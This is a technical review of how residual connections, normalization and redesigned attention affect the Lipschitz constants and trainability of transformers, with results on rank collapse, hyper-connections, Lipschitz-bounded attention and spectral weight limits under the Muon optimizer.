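A post-LN layer, Norm(X + Attention(X)), normalizes the sum. Let M be the Jacobian of normalization and B that of attention. The layer's Jacobian is M(I + B), and two layers give

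M₂(I + B₂)M₁(I + B₁) = M₂M₁ + M₂B₂M₁ + M₂M₁B₁ + M₂B₂M₁B₁.

With pre-LN, one copy of a small input change therefore reaches the end of the stack unaltered, and the other terms add to it or cancel it. With post-LN, even the part that bypasses both attention layers passes through both normalizations. Backpropagation multiplies gradients by the transposes of the same matrices, so a pre-LN network also carries one copy of the gradient back unaltered.

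The identity term doesn't guarantee a large gradient. Emadi shows this with an example in which successive layers multiply a single number alternately by 1 + a and 1 − a. Every layer has the form x + f(x), but with a = 0.5, 24 layers shrink a change in the input to 0.75¹², or about 3%, of its original size. The upper bound on how much the layers can amplify a change, (1 + a)²⁴, is about 17,000.

Pre-LN also makes each branch less sensitive as the residual stream grows, because normalization divides by the token's spread. Suppose the stream starts with spread 1 and each block adds an independent output of spread 1. The spread before the k-th addition is then √k. If each block has Lipschitz constant 1 on its normalized input and γ = 1, the product of the factors 1 + 1/√k over 24 additions is about 1,100, compared with 17 million without normalization. This product is only an upper bound on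 the sensitivity at inputs where the spread grows this way.

For post-LN, Emadi proved that the term containing only normalizations (M₂M₁ in the two-layer case) shrinks exponentially with depth if the ratio of max|γ| to a token's spread stays below 1 by a fixed margin for every token at every layer.

For example, when γ = 1, a normalized token has spread 1. If a block adds an independent output of spread 0.5, the sum has spread 1.12, and the next normalization multiplies changes by at most 0.89. Over the 72 normalizations of a 36-layer model, this term would shrink to about 0.0003. Emadi did not measure whether trained models meet the condition. Even if they do, the terms that pass through attention could keep the full Jacobian large.

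Of the 774-million-parameter training runs described earlier, three used pre-LN and three used post-LN. The pre-LN runs all reached a loss of about 4.51. One post-LN run reached 4.98, and the other two stalled near 7.67. In the stalled runs, the parameter gradients in the first 34 layers were at most 0.000007, compared with 0.04 in the last layer.

One would expect such small gradients if the signal fades on its way back. But gradients with respect to weights also depend on the activations, and Emadi does not claim that they identify the cause. Emadi also removed an earlier version's claims about how weights should scale with depth after reviewers found an error in the derivation.

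### Tokens that become alike

Without the identity path, attention can erase the differences between tokens. *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) studies networks of attention layers with no residual connections or feed-forward layers. It proves that if the tokens start close enough together, they converge to the same vector at a doubly exponential rate in depth. This is known as rank collapse, because a matrix with identical rows has rank at most 1.

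The cubic rate comes from softmax. Write each token as x_i = x̄ + r_i, where x̄ is a common vector and the r_i are small, of order r. The score of tokens i and j then contains r_iAr_jᵀ, which is of order r², and x̄Ar_jᵀ, which is the same in every row. The remaining terms don't depend on j, so they cancel in softmax. Two rows of attention weights therefore differ only by order r². The values being averaged differ by order r, so the outputs differ by order r³.

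Two one-dimensional tokens start at 1.1 and 0.9, with A = V = 1. After one attention layer they are 1.011 and 1.009, so their difference has fallen from 0.2 to 0.002. After a second layer the difference is about 0.000000002.

Whether tokens collapse depends on how far apart they start. If one layer turns a difference r into at most Cr³, the difference is certain to shrink only when r is below 1/√C, and C grows with the weights. The tokens 10 and −10 don't collapse under the same weights, because each has a score of 100 with itself and −100 with the other, so attention returns each almost unchanged.

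Dong and colleagues found collapse well outside the range their theorem covers. They removed the residual connections from BERT and two related models, ALBERT and XLNet, and ran 32 passages of 128 tokens through them. The token representations quickly became alike in all three models, before and after training. Keeping the feed-forward layers did not seem to help, but their inputs were unlike those in training, and Dong and colleagues expected a retrained network to collapse more slowly.

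The collapsed network responds to changes that the tokens share, but hardly at all to changes in the difference between them. If the tokens 1.1 and 0.9 both increase by 0.01, the outputs also increase by about 0.01. If the tokens move by 0.01 in opposite directions, the difference between the outputs hardly changes. An attacker can't exploit these opposite movements, but later layers can barely tell which token was larger. The Lipschitz constant doesn't reveal this loss because it measures only how much the network stretches the direction it stretches most.

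With residual connections, the tokens can stay apart at any depth. Dong and colleagues prove this with the case where every value matrix is zero, so attention adds nothing and the tokens pass through unchanged. This shows only that some weights avoid collapse, and they leave a tight lower bound for general weights as an open problem.

They also tested how much trained networks depend on short paths. Multiplying out the residual layers splits an attention network into paths. At each layer, a path either passes through one head or bypasses attention. A network with six layers and two heads per layer has 12 paths that pass through only one head in total and 64 that pass through six. In small networks trained to memorize labels, sort letters or find the outer points of a set, the one-head paths gave accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 respectively, while long paths did little better than guessing.

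Feed-forward layers can slow the collapse by enlarging the remaining differences. In Dong and colleagues' bound, a larger Lipschitz constant for these layers means slower convergence, but they note that it also makes the model less robust to changes in its input.

They conclude that layer normalization does not prevent collapse, but their formula divides each feature by its standard deviation across tokens, whereas transformers divide each token by its own standard deviation. The conclusion still holds for tokens that are already very close if LayerNorm's ε is positive, because LayerNorm enlarges their differences by at most a constant factor while attention reduces them to the order of their cube.

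### When a residual layer can be inverted

If f has a constant L below 1, x + f(x) can't merge two different inputs. The branch can cancel at most a fraction L of the distance between them, so

‖(x + f(x)) − (y + f(y))‖ ≥ (1 − L)‖x − y‖.

One can recover x from the output z by starting with any guess and repeatedly replacing it with z − f(guess). Each round multiplies the error by at most L. With L = 0.5, 20 rounds reduce the error to less than a millionth of its starting size, and with L = 0.9 this takes 132 rounds. L = 1 is not enough, because f(x) = −x gives z = 0 for every x.

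The inverse has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/(1 − L). With L = 0.9, a small error in the output of one layer can become ten times as large in the recovered input, and the bound on this growth over 24 layers is a factor of 10²⁴.

For attention without a mask or position-dependent terms, the lower bound also limits how much a layer can shrink the distance between tokens. Swapping two input tokens swaps the corresponding outputs, so applying the inequality to the original and swapped sequences shows that the distance between the two tokens after the layer is at least 1 − L times the distance before it. A residual attention layer with L = 0.5 can therefore at most halve the distance between tokens, so it can't reduce a small distance to its cube.

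The weighted average has a similar lower bound: each layer preserves at least a fraction 1 − (L + 1)/N of the distance between any two inputs, provided this fraction is positive. With L = 1 and N = 24 layers, the whole stack preserves at least (22/24)²⁴, or about 12%, of the distance and never increases it, so it has a low Lipschitz constant without merging distinct inputs.

Ordinary dot-product attention can have a constant well above 1 even on normalized tokens, so these guarantees usually don't apply to it.

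### Several residual streams

Some recent language models replace the single residual stream with several parallel ones. In this design, called hyper-connections, each layer reads a weighted sum of the streams, processes it and writes the result back to all of them:

S′ = HS + w · f(rS).

The rows of S are the streams for one token, r and w hold the read and write weights, and H is a small matrix that mixes the streams. An ordinary residual connection has one stream and H = 1. With several streams, the path around the blocks multiplies the signal by each layer's H in turn. If every H stretches the same direction by 10%, the signal in that direction grows 3,000-fold over 84 layers.

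*mHC*, a 2025 paper by Xie, Wei and colleagues at DeepSeek, reports growth of this size in a model with 27 billion parameters and four streams. The team multiplied the mixing matrices across layers, then measured the product's largest absolute row sum for the forward signal and its largest absolute column sum for the gradient. These gains peaked at about 3,000. The model's loss also jumped around training step 12,000.

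Manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC) remedy this by making H doubly stochastic, so its entries are nonnegative and every row and column sums to 1. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) notes that such a matrix has spectral norm exactly 1. A product of doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so for fixed matrices the path around the blocks is non-expansive at any depth.

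mHC constructs H by exponentiating a matrix of learned scores and then applying 20 rounds of the same alternating rescaling as Sinkhorn attention. Each round rescales the rows last, so the row sums are exact and the column sums are slightly off. Across layers, the largest gain was about 1.6, compared with 3,000 before. A matrix with nonnegative entries, row sums of 1 and no column sum above 1.6 has a spectral norm of at most √1.6, or about 1.26.

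*cmHC* (2026) describes a variant, mHC-lite, that avoids the approximation by making H a weighted average of all permutation matrices. The number of these matrices grows from 24 for four streams to 40,320 for eight.

The constraint preserves the average of the streams but not their differences. *The Birkhoff Geometry of Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) proves that mHC acts on this average exactly as a residual network does. But if each of two streams keeps 90% of itself and takes 10% from the other at every layer, their original difference shrinks to 0.5% of its initial size after 24 layers. This resembles rank collapse, with streams in place of tokens, although the blocks can add new differences between the streams.

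A gain of 1.6 leaves out the blocks, so it is also not a Lipschitz constant for the model. In mHC, each read weight is below 1 and each write weight is below 2. With four streams and fixed weights, the branch's Lipschitz constant can therefore be up to 8L, compared with L in an ordinary residual layer. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on another language model, keeps the doubly stochastic mixing but changes the scale of the write weights to stop repeated amplification from producing extreme activations in deep layers.

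mHC computes H from the streams, so a change in the input also changes H, just as it changes the weights in attention. The effect is milder in mHC because H depends on a normalized copy of the streams, but it can still raise the layer's Lipschitz constant above 1.

The design makes training more stable. Xie and colleagues' 27-billion-parameter model trained without the jump and finished with a loss 0.021 below that of an ordinary residual network. mHC added 6.7% to the training time. DeepSeek then used mHC in two much larger models, with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Xie and colleagues did not test robustness to adversarial inputs.

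The mixing itself may be unnecessary. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, trained versions of a 15-billion-parameter model that differed in H:

| Residual design | Loss | Average score on five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| One stream | 1.678 | 52.4 |
| Four streams, unconstrained H | 1.657 | 56.2 |
| Four streams, doubly stochastic H | 1.659 | 55.0 |
| Four streams, H = identity | 1.660 | 55.4 |

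Most of the improvement remained when the streams did not mix at all. Xie and colleagues attributed most of the gain to mixing, but they had added mixing first, with fixed read and write weights. Zhang and colleagues found that learned read and write weights without mixing, or unconstrained mixing with those weights fixed, each gave results comparable to mHC.

Their own design, SimpleHC, therefore sets H to the identity, so the path around the blocks has a gain of exactly 1 and needs no approximation. SimpleHC matched mHC's performance in a 30-billion-parameter model. It added 2.4% to the training time at the largest width they tested, while mHC added 7% to 27% across their tests.

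## Attention redesigned to have a known Lipschitz bound

Dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant because tokens that are far apart can receive nearly equal scores. A small change in the query then shifts weight between distant values. A redesign can prevent this by making scores fall as tokens move apart, or by limiting the sizes of the scores and values. Both approaches restrict which tokens a head can attend to, or how strongly.

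### L2 attention

Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with the negative squared distance between a query and a key:

score of token i with token j = −‖x_iW_Q − x_jW_K‖² / √k.

Expanding the square gives twice the dot product minus the squared lengths of the query and the key. The query's squared length is the same for every score in a row, so it cancels in the softmax. L2 attention is therefore dot-product attention with doubled scores and a penalty on long keys.

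The bound requires queries and keys to share one matrix, W_Q = W_K. Each token is then at distance 0 from itself, so its score with itself is 0, the highest possible. If another token's score is −u, its weight is at most e^(−u). The weight multiplied by u is therefore at most u·e^(−u), which never exceeds 0.37, so a distant token's small weight offsets its distance.

For the tokens 0, s and −s from the earlier example, the derivative of the first output with respect to its own token was 67 at s = 10. With L2 attention, this derivative is almost exactly 1 at s = 10 and does not exceed 1.65 for any s.

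If W_Q and W_K differ, distant tokens can again receive equal weight. Suppose W_Q = 1, W_K = −1 and the tokens are t, 0 and −2t. The first token's query is t, and the three keys are −t, 0 and 2t. The last two keys are each a distance t from the query, while the token's own key is 2t away. For large t, the weights are therefore about 0, 1/2 and 1/2, and the derivative is about −2t², or −200 for t = 10.

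Kim and colleagues also multiply each head's values by W_QW_Qᵀ/√k. A head reduces d numbers to k, so W_Q discards some directions, and tokens can be far apart in those directions without affecting the scores. Suppose W_Q keeps only the first coordinate and the tokens are (0, 0), (1, s) and (−1, −s). The first token's scores are 0, −1 and −1 for every s. Moving that token by a small ε along the first axis moves its output by about 0.85εs along the second axis, so the sensitivity again grows without limit as s increases. The extra multiplication prevents this by removing the second coordinate from the values.

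Both changes limit what a head can do. Since a token gives itself the highest score, it can't put more than half its attention weight on any other single token. The head can also pass on only the information it uses for matching. Kim and colleagues see little harm in the extra multiplication because the value matrix is still unconstrained, but that matrix can't restore directions that W_Q has discarded, so another head would have to pass them on.

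### How the L2 bound grows

The bound depends on how large the weighted average of squared distances can get. Suppose the other n − 1 tokens all have score −u with the first token. The weighted average of u over the row is

(n − 1)u / (e^u + n − 1).

Its maximum is the number g that solves g·e^(g+1) = n − 1, and unequal scores can't produce a larger value. The maximum is 2.63 for 100 tokens and 6.36 for 10,000, so it grows slightly more slowly than log n.

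Before multiplication by the norms of the weight matrices, Kim and colleagues' bounds are

4g + 1/√k, if the largest change to any single coordinate measures the change, and
√(n/k) · (4g + 1), in the Frobenius norm.

The first bound grows like log n and the second, the Frobenius bound, like √n · log n. For heads of width 64, the first rises from 10.6 at 100 tokens to 25.6 at 10,000, and the second from 14.4 to 330. Both bounds hold for tokens of any magnitude. The factor 1/√k in the values helps keep the Frobenius bound small by dividing every output by 8. Without it, the bound at 100 tokens would be 115.

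The printed Frobenius formula contains ‖W_Q‖₂ to the first power, but the correct factor is ‖W_Q‖₂², which is larger when the norm exceeds 1. Doubling W_Q has the same effect as doubling all the tokens and then doubling the output, so it multiplies the layer's Lipschitz constant by four.

Kim and colleagues tested the first bound by searching for the inputs that gave a single head on one-dimensional tokens the largest Jacobian norm. They used 50 random starting points for each of several sequence lengths between 100 and 1,000 tokens. The largest norms they found grew with log n at nearly the same rate as the bound but stayed below it. They could not tell whether the gap came from an incomplete search or from a loose constant in the bound.

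In this one-dimensional case, the factor 4 can't be improved. With one token at 0, 50 at 1.91 and 50 at −1.91, the absolute derivatives of the first output add up to 10.1, and the bound for 101 tokens is 11.5.

### Invertible layers and language modelling

Kim and colleagues repeated the inversion test described earlier, this time with L2 attention. The iterative method, which had failed for dot-product attention, recovered the inputs when the multiplier on attention was small enough.

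To guarantee invertibility, one has to divide the layer by its bound. Kim and colleagues measured the cost on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, with transformers that predict one character at a time. This table shows the test loss (lower is better) for training with a fixed learning rate:

| Attention | 2 layers | 10 layers | 18 layers | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 1.061 | 1.025 | training failed | 1.017 (8 layers) |
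| L2, shared matrix | 1.168 | 1.019 | 1.034 | 1.008 (12 layers) |
| L2, divided by its bound | 1.246 | 1.072 | 1.031 | 1.029 (16 layers) |

The bounded version needed twice as many layers to come within 0.012 of the dot-product model. Both L2 versions trained successfully at 18 layers, while dot-product attention failed to train beyond 10. With tuned learning rates, L2 attention with separate query and key matrices performed about as well as dot-product attention. Using one matrix for both made it slightly worse, and adding parameters to compensate did not help. The limit on how much weight one token can put on another may explain the drop in performance.

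Invertible attention can be used in normalizing flows, which generate images by transforming random noise through invertible steps. Mukherjee, Patro and Namboodiri (2021), in *Attentive Contractive Flow with Lipschitz Constrained Self-Attention*, added L2 attention to three such models. In one of them, this lowered the loss from 4.01 to 3.86 bits per dimension on ImageNet images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, but raised it from 3.28 to 3.34 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

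The attention layer outputs X + γ · F(X)/L, where F is L2 attention, L is an upper bound on F's Lipschitz constant, and γ is a learned number. Although F/L is non-expansive, the Lipschitz constant of the whole layer can be as large as 1 + |γ|. When the layer sits inside a larger branch, that branch is guaranteed to be a contraction only if the convolutions around the layer have Lipschitz constants small enough to offset the layer's.

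### LipschitzNorm

Dasoulas, Scaman and Virmaux kept the dot product but divided the scores by a number computed from the input. Their paper, *Lipschitz Normalization for Self-Attention Layers with Application to Graph Neural Networks*, calls the method LipschitzNorm. For transformers, the score is

q_i · k_j / max(uv, uw, vw),

where u is the Frobenius norm of all the queries together, v is the length of the longest key and w is the length of the longest value. No score can then exceed 1 in absolute value, so the attention weights stay fairly even. The denominator also grows with the values, which offsets the large output changes that distant values would otherwise cause.

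In the Frobenius norm, the resulting bound is e^√3 + 2√6, or about 10.6, for any number of tokens and any input. It covers changes to the queries, keys and values, so a bound for changes to the tokens also includes the norms of the weight matrices.

The bound does not grow with sequence length, partly because the scores shrink as the sequence gets longer. With 100 queries of equal norm, u is ten times the norm of each, so no score exceeds 0.1 in absolute value. The largest weight in a row is then at most 1.22 times the smallest, so the head nearly averages all the tokens.

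Graph attention networks avoid this problem. Each node attends only to its neighbours, and the query is a learned parameter. The denominator is the norm of the query parameters times the largest norm among the neighbours' vectors, so the scores need not shrink as neighbours are added.

Dasoulas and colleagues found that LipschitzNorm helped mostly in deep networks. During 100 passes through the Cora dataset, gradients in an ordinary 20-layer graph attention network grew to about 10⁸, but they stayed stable with LipschitzNorm. Test accuracy on Cora changed as follows:

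| Network | 15 layers | 30 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| With residual connections | 76.1% | 63.5% |
| With LipschitzNorm | 79.4% | 69.3% |
| With both | 80.2% | 69.4% |

In another test, the network had to carry information from the leaves of a tree to its root. At tree depth 10, it reached 68.3% training accuracy with LipschitzNorm, 47.8% with a competing normalization and less than 25% without normalization.

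LipschitzNorm helped less where depth mattered less. On the standard version of Cora, the best network with LipschitzNorm reached 83.1%, compared with 82.3% for a two-layer network without it. The Lipschitz bound alone also can't explain the stable training, because it is at least 2.8 per layer, which multiplies to more than 10¹³ over 30 layers.

### LipsFormer

*LipsFormer* replaces each query q with q/√(‖q‖² + ε) and normalizes the keys and values in the same way. It multiplies the query-key dot products by τ and the output by ν, so every score lies between −τ and τ and no output is longer than ν. The design is called scaled cosine similarity attention because the dot product of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them.

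The normalization has a Lipschitz constant of 1/√ε, reached at vectors of length zero, and the published bound contains this factor. For ν = τ = 1 and weight matrices of spectral norm 1, it is

(2n(n − 1) + 2(n − 1) + 2n) / √ε.

With 100 tokens and ε = 10⁻⁵, this is 6.4 million. The growth like n² comes from the proof. Applying the earlier argument about values, keys and queries to vectors of length at most 1 gives

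ν(√n(1 + τ) + τ) / √ε,

which is about 6,600 in the same case. Most of what remains is the factor 1/√ε, which matters only for tokens whose query, key or value is close to zero.

That factor also drew criticism from Newhouse and colleagues, who point out that LipsFormer's official code sets ε = 0 when it normalizes queries and keys. They write that this may make a Lipschitz bound impossible. The published theorem indeed gives no finite bound in that case, just as LayerNorm has none without its ε.

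LipsFormer replaces LayerNorm with CenterNorm and multiplies each residual branch by a small learned vector α. At the start of training, it also divides each convolution and feed-forward matrix by its largest singular value.

*LipsFormer*'s theorem for the whole network sets α to 1 divided by the number of residual blocks and gives the bound e^κ, where κ is the largest constant of any branch. With κ in the thousands, this bound has no practical meaning. The smallest tested model has 25 blocks, so the theorem requires α = 0.04, but the best starting value in experiments was 0.2. Nothing limits α or the weight matrices during training, although the paper notes that one could restrict α.

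On ImageNet, LipsFormer models with 24, 38 and 83 million parameters reached 83.5%, 83.8% and 84.6% accuracy, compared with 82.7%, 83.6% and 84.2% for the corresponding versions of CSwin, the vision transformer they build on. LipsFormer trained without warmup, the usual practice of raising the learning rate gradually from a very low value.

Shorter training runs with the smallest model show where the gains came from:

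| Change to LipsFormer | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 81.6% |
| L2 attention | 81.3% |
| Dot-product attention | diverged |
| LayerNorm instead of CenterNorm | did not converge |
| No normalization | 80.3% |
| No added convolutions | 80.7% |
| Standard (Xavier) initialization | 81.6% |

The added convolutions account for 0.9 points, about as much as the advantage over CSwin. Initializing the matrices with spectral norm 1 brought no gain over standard initialization. The failure of dot-product attention is also weaker evidence than it seems, because CenterNorm doesn't limit the size of token vectors and these runs had no warmup. CSwin trains with dot products, LayerNorm and warmup.

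### Dividing by the head width

The attention in *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm* divides the dot product by k instead of √k and relies on queries, keys and values with a root mean square of at most 1. Each of these vectors then has length at most √k, so the scores lie between −1 and 1.

The constant is 1 when the size of a change is measured by its largest root mean square over the tokens. A change of size a in either the queries or the keys alters every score by at most a. The values have a root mean square of at most 1, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the output also moves by at most a. Attention averages the values, so a change in them can't grow. The output therefore moves by at most the sum of the sizes of the changes to queries, keys and values, at any sequence length.

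The paper notes that no such bound is possible with division by √k. For example, suppose a query is zero, one key has all entries 1 and the other has all entries −1, and the values equal the keys. If every entry of the query rises by a small δ, every entry of the output rises by about δ with division by k, but by about √k · δ with division by √k, which is 8δ for a head of width k = 64.

The smaller scores also prevent a head from concentrating on one token. With scores between −1 and 1, no weight can be more than e² (about 7.4) times another, so one token among 100 can receive at most about 7% of the weight. Dividing by √64 allows scores between −8 and 8, so one token can receive more than 99.99%. A model can recover this ability by learning larger queries and keys, but the inputs then fall outside the set for which the constant is 1.

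Any design that bounds the attention scores has a conflict between concentrating attention on a few tokens and keeping the Lipschitz bound small. To put half its weight on one token out of 10,000 when the others have equal scores, a head needs a score gap of 9.2. LipsFormer can reach that gap with τ = 4.6, but raising τ also raises its Lipschitz bound, because τ multiplies two of the bound's terms.

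### Aiming for a constant of exactly 1

Xu and colleagues proposed One-Lipschitz Self-Attention in *Certifiably Robust Transformers with 1-Lipschitz Self-Attention* (2023). The design makes all the linear operations in attention orthogonal and bounds the whole layer's Lipschitz constant by a weighted sum of the Lipschitz constants of the softmax entries. On several language tasks, it outperformed earlier methods of certifying transformers. Dot-product attention is not globally Lipschitz even when every weight is 1, so a constant of 1 requires bounded tokens or a changed score in addition to orthogonal matrices.

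Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, start from gradient descent. For a query token x and context tokens y₁, …, yₙ, their layer computes

x − η · Σ_j P_j A y_j, with P_j proportional to exp(x · A y_j).

The sum is ordinary softmax attention with value matrix A. It is also the gradient, with respect to x, of the convex function log Σ_j exp(x · A y_j), so the layer takes one gradient descent step of size η on that function.

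The Jacobian with respect to x is I − ηC, where C is the covariance of the vectors A y_j under the attention weights. The same kind of covariance makes the Jacobian of ordinary attention unbounded, but here it has a minus sign. If no A y_j is longer than M, the eigenvalues of C lie between 0 and M². For any η up to 2/M², the eigenvalues of the Jacobian then lie between −1 and 1, so the layer is 1-Lipschitz in x.

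This guarantee covers changes to the query while the context stays fixed. In self-attention, the query is part of the context, and the constant can then exceed 1. For example, if the tokens are single numbers between −1 and 1, all equal to x, with A = −1 and η = 2, the layer maps every token to 3x. Furuya and colleagues prove that the constant with respect to the context is finite on bounded inputs, but not that it is at most 1.

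They combine this attention with feed-forward layers of the form x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b), which are 1-Lipschitz over all inputs when τ is at most 2/‖W‖₂². They then prove a universal approximation theorem for these networks. On a bounded set of tokens, the networks can approximate, as closely as one likes, any real-valued function that is 1-Lipschitz in the query and C-Lipschitz in the context, for a chosen constant C. The distance between two contexts is how far tokens have to move on average to turn one into the other. The approximating networks satisfy the same two Lipschitz bounds, and the theorem holds for any number of tokens.

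The proof uses the fact that the maximum or minimum of any two networks in the class is also in the class. It also uses the fact that, for any two inputs, some network in the class takes any pair of values that differ by strictly less than the Lipschitz bound allows. One can then build an approximation from maxima and minima of simple networks. This argument does not extend to vector outputs, because vectors have no natural maximum.

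The theorem's networks begin and end with linear maps of unrestricted size, and the proof simply selects the networks that satisfy the limits. Anyone training such a network would have to restrict those maps separately. Furuya and colleagues add that η depends on the set of inputs reaching each layer, which is hard to estimate. Their paper has no training experiments.

They also describe a related anonymous submission from 2026, *Globally 1-Lipschitz Attention Without Sequence-Length Dependence*, which uses proximal maps instead of explicit steps. A proximal map of a convex function is non-expansive for every step size, so the step doesn't have to shrink for larger inputs. But evaluating a proximal map generally requires solving a small optimization problem.

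### Sigmoid and Sinkhorn attention

Two other alternatives to softmax keep the dot product. Sigmoid attention passes each score through a sigmoid separately, so the weights in a row need not sum to 1. It is not globally Lipschitz, because for the tokens 0, s and −s, the derivative of the first output with respect to its own token is s²/2 + 1/2, which grows without bound as s increases.

On bounded tokens, subtracting log n from every score gives sigmoid attention a Lipschitz bound that doesn't depend on the sequence length n. If the scores lie between −c and c before the subtraction, with c = ‖A‖₂R² as before, each weight is at most e^c/n. Adding the contributions of values, keys and queries gives a Frobenius bound of ‖V‖₂(1 + 2c)e^c, or 8.2‖V‖₂ for c = 1. Without the subtraction, the constant can grow in proportion to n, because the head adds up the tokens instead of averaging them.

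Sinkhorn attention keeps the tokens from all copying one outlier, but with dot-product scores it still has no global Lipschitz bound. Suppose the tokens are (5, 5) and (−5, −5), and A is diagonal with entries 1 and −1. All four scores are zero, so each output is the midpoint between the tokens. Moving the first token by a small ε at right angles to the line between them moves its output by about 50ε. Doubling both tokens raises this to about 200ε. The earlier bound for Sinkhorn attention, which doesn't depend on sequence length, can therefore apply to dot-product scores only when the tokens are bounded.

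### Comparing the designs

This table compares the designs that aim for a known bound, with ordinary attention for reference:

| Design | Inputs the bound covers | Growth with n tokens | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dot product | Tokens of length at most R | √n | Large language models |
| L2 attention | All | √n · log n (Frobenius), log n (largest coordinate) | 18-layer character model |
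| LipschitzNorm | All | None | 30-layer graph networks |
| LipsFormer | All, if ε > 0 | n² as published, √n by the argument above | Image classifier with 83 million parameters |
| Division by k | Queries, keys and values with root mean square at most 1 | None (max-token) | Language model with 145 million parameters |
| One-Lipschitz Self-Attention | Bounded tokens, if scores are dot products | Constant 1 by design | Several language tasks |
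| Gradient step | Bounded tokens, changes to the query only | None | Theory only |

The 145-million-parameter test comes from Newhouse and colleagues, who built on the attention that divides by k. Not all the sizes in the last column are for models that kept their bound. For example, LipsFormer controls its weight matrices only at the start of training.

### Why large language models still use dot products

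Large language models continue to rely on dot-product attention, as Luo and colleagues note in their 2026 survey. The published experiments suggest several reasons.

Bounding attention's Lipschitz constant lowers accuracy or requires more layers. Kim and colleagues' models needed more layers when attention was divided by its bound. The effect is likely to be worse for long texts, because the L2 bound grows with length and dividing by it weakens the signal. LipschitzNorm avoids a growing bound, but its attention scores shrink. These limits make it difficult to pick out one token among thousands, which language models often need to do.

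Bounding attention alone also does little to keep the whole model's Lipschitz bound small. Newhouse and colleagues matched the accuracy of their ordinary 145-million-parameter model only with a total bound of 10²⁶⁴. Gupta and Verma reported in *CertViT* that earlier methods of training Lipschitz-bounded networks from scratch were limited to fewer than 6 million parameters. In *LipShiFT*, Menon, Franco and Günnemann named attention and large inputs as the main obstacles to tight bounds for vision transformers, and used a model that mixes image patches by shifting them instead of using attention.

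Stable training is the benefit best supported by experiments, but developers can get it with simpler methods. Newhouse and colleagues list two remedies for attention scores that grow too large during training. QK norm normalizes queries and keys before the dot product, much as LipsFormer does. MuonClip, an optimizer that has been used to train a trillion-parameter model, limits the query and key weights directly.

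QK norm limits the scores but does not give a global Lipschitz bound, because the values can still be far apart. For the tokens 0, s and −s, the derivative of attention grows in proportion to s. Language model developers have adopted QK norm, which stabilizes training, but not the other changes these designs use to guarantee a Lipschitz bound.

Brau and colleagues likewise conclude that Lipschitz attention currently suits stable training better than certification, though they consider it an open question whether training needs the Lipschitz property at all. *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization*, by Ye, Ma and colleagues, proposes a Lipschitz-regularized transformer for a different purpose, to make predictions less overconfident.

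## Training whole transformers under a Lipschitz limit

LipsFormer controls its weight matrices only at the start of training, so its Lipschitz bound can grow with every later update. Newhouse and colleagues enforce a bound throughout training. Their transformer has no layer normalization and uses the weighted residuals and attention divided by head width described earlier. After every update, they limit the norm of each weight matrix. Together, these architectural choices and weight limits give a Lipschitz bound for the whole model.

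### Ways to limit a weight matrix

A linear layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest singular value of its matrix. Newhouse and colleagues multiply this value by √(d_in/d_out), where d_in and d_out are the widths of the layer's input and output. This factor is 1 for square matrices. If the rescaled value is 1, multiplying a vector by the matrix never increases the root mean square of the vector's entries.

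They compared seven ways to limit this norm. Suppose that an update leaves a square matrix with singular values 1.03, 1.02 and 0.5, and that the limit is 1:

| Method | Effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | Shrinks the whole matrix by a fixed fraction, here 3% | 0.999, 0.989, 0.485 |
| Spectral weight decay | Shrinks only the largest singular value by a fixed fraction, here 3% | 0.999, 1.02, 0.5 |
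| Spectral normalization | Rescales the whole matrix so that its norm equals the limit | 1, 0.990, 0.485 |
| Stiefel projection | Pushes every singular value to 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Spectral hammer | Sets the largest singular value to the limit | 1, 1.02, 0.5 |
| Spectral hard cap | Lowers all singular values above the limit to the limit | 1, 1, 0.5 |
| Spectral soft cap | Approximates the hard cap with a smooth function | 1.000, 0.991, 0.499 |

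The spectral hammer leaves the second singular value above the limit. Spectral normalization enforces the limit but also shrinks singular values that were already within it. The two caps avoid both problems.

Computing all the singular values after every update would be slow, so the soft cap uses polynomials. The product WWᵀW has the same singular vectors as W, and its singular values are the cubes of W's. A polynomial with only odd powers can therefore change every singular value without computing them. The soft cap replaces each singular value x with x − αx³ and then applies x + αx³ to the result. For small α, the two steps together lower x by about 3α²x⁵, so a singular value half as large falls by about 1/32 as much.

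### Why Muon makes a hard limit possible

A limit on a weight matrix's spectral norm holds only if the correction after each update removes at least as much norm as the update can add. With AdamW, the usual optimizer for transformers, the possible increase is hard to know in advance because AdamW scales each entry of the update separately. If every entry of a 768 × 768 matrix changes by η, the update's spectral norm can range from about 28η to 768η, depending on the signs of the changes.

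Muon, a newer optimizer, averages recent gradients into a matrix, replaces all of its singular values with numbers close to 1, and multiplies the result by the learning rate η. Each update has a spectral norm of about η, so it can raise the weights' norm by at most about η. Newhouse and colleagues prove that there is a smallest α for which the soft cap exactly offsets this growth. With a limit of 1 and η = 0.03, α is about 0.098, the value used in the table. Their calculation allows for Muon's approximation, which can produce singular values of up to 1.145.

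Muon also turns weight decay into a hard limit on each matrix's norm. With decay strength λ and learning rate η, a matrix with norm w has a norm of at most w(1 − λη) + η after the next step. This bound equals w when w = 1/λ, so a matrix that starts below 1/λ stays below it. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, extend the proof to inexact updates. They describe the limit as a structural property, not a tight robustness certificate. At their training decay strength of 0.0005, the limit is about 2,000 for each matrix.

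Such a high limit leaves room for spectral norms to grow, and *Muown* (2026) reports that they drifted upward as a 500-million-parameter model trained with plain Muon. The largest row norm of each matrix rose in step with its spectral norm, and fixing the row norms at their starting values removed the systematic growth.

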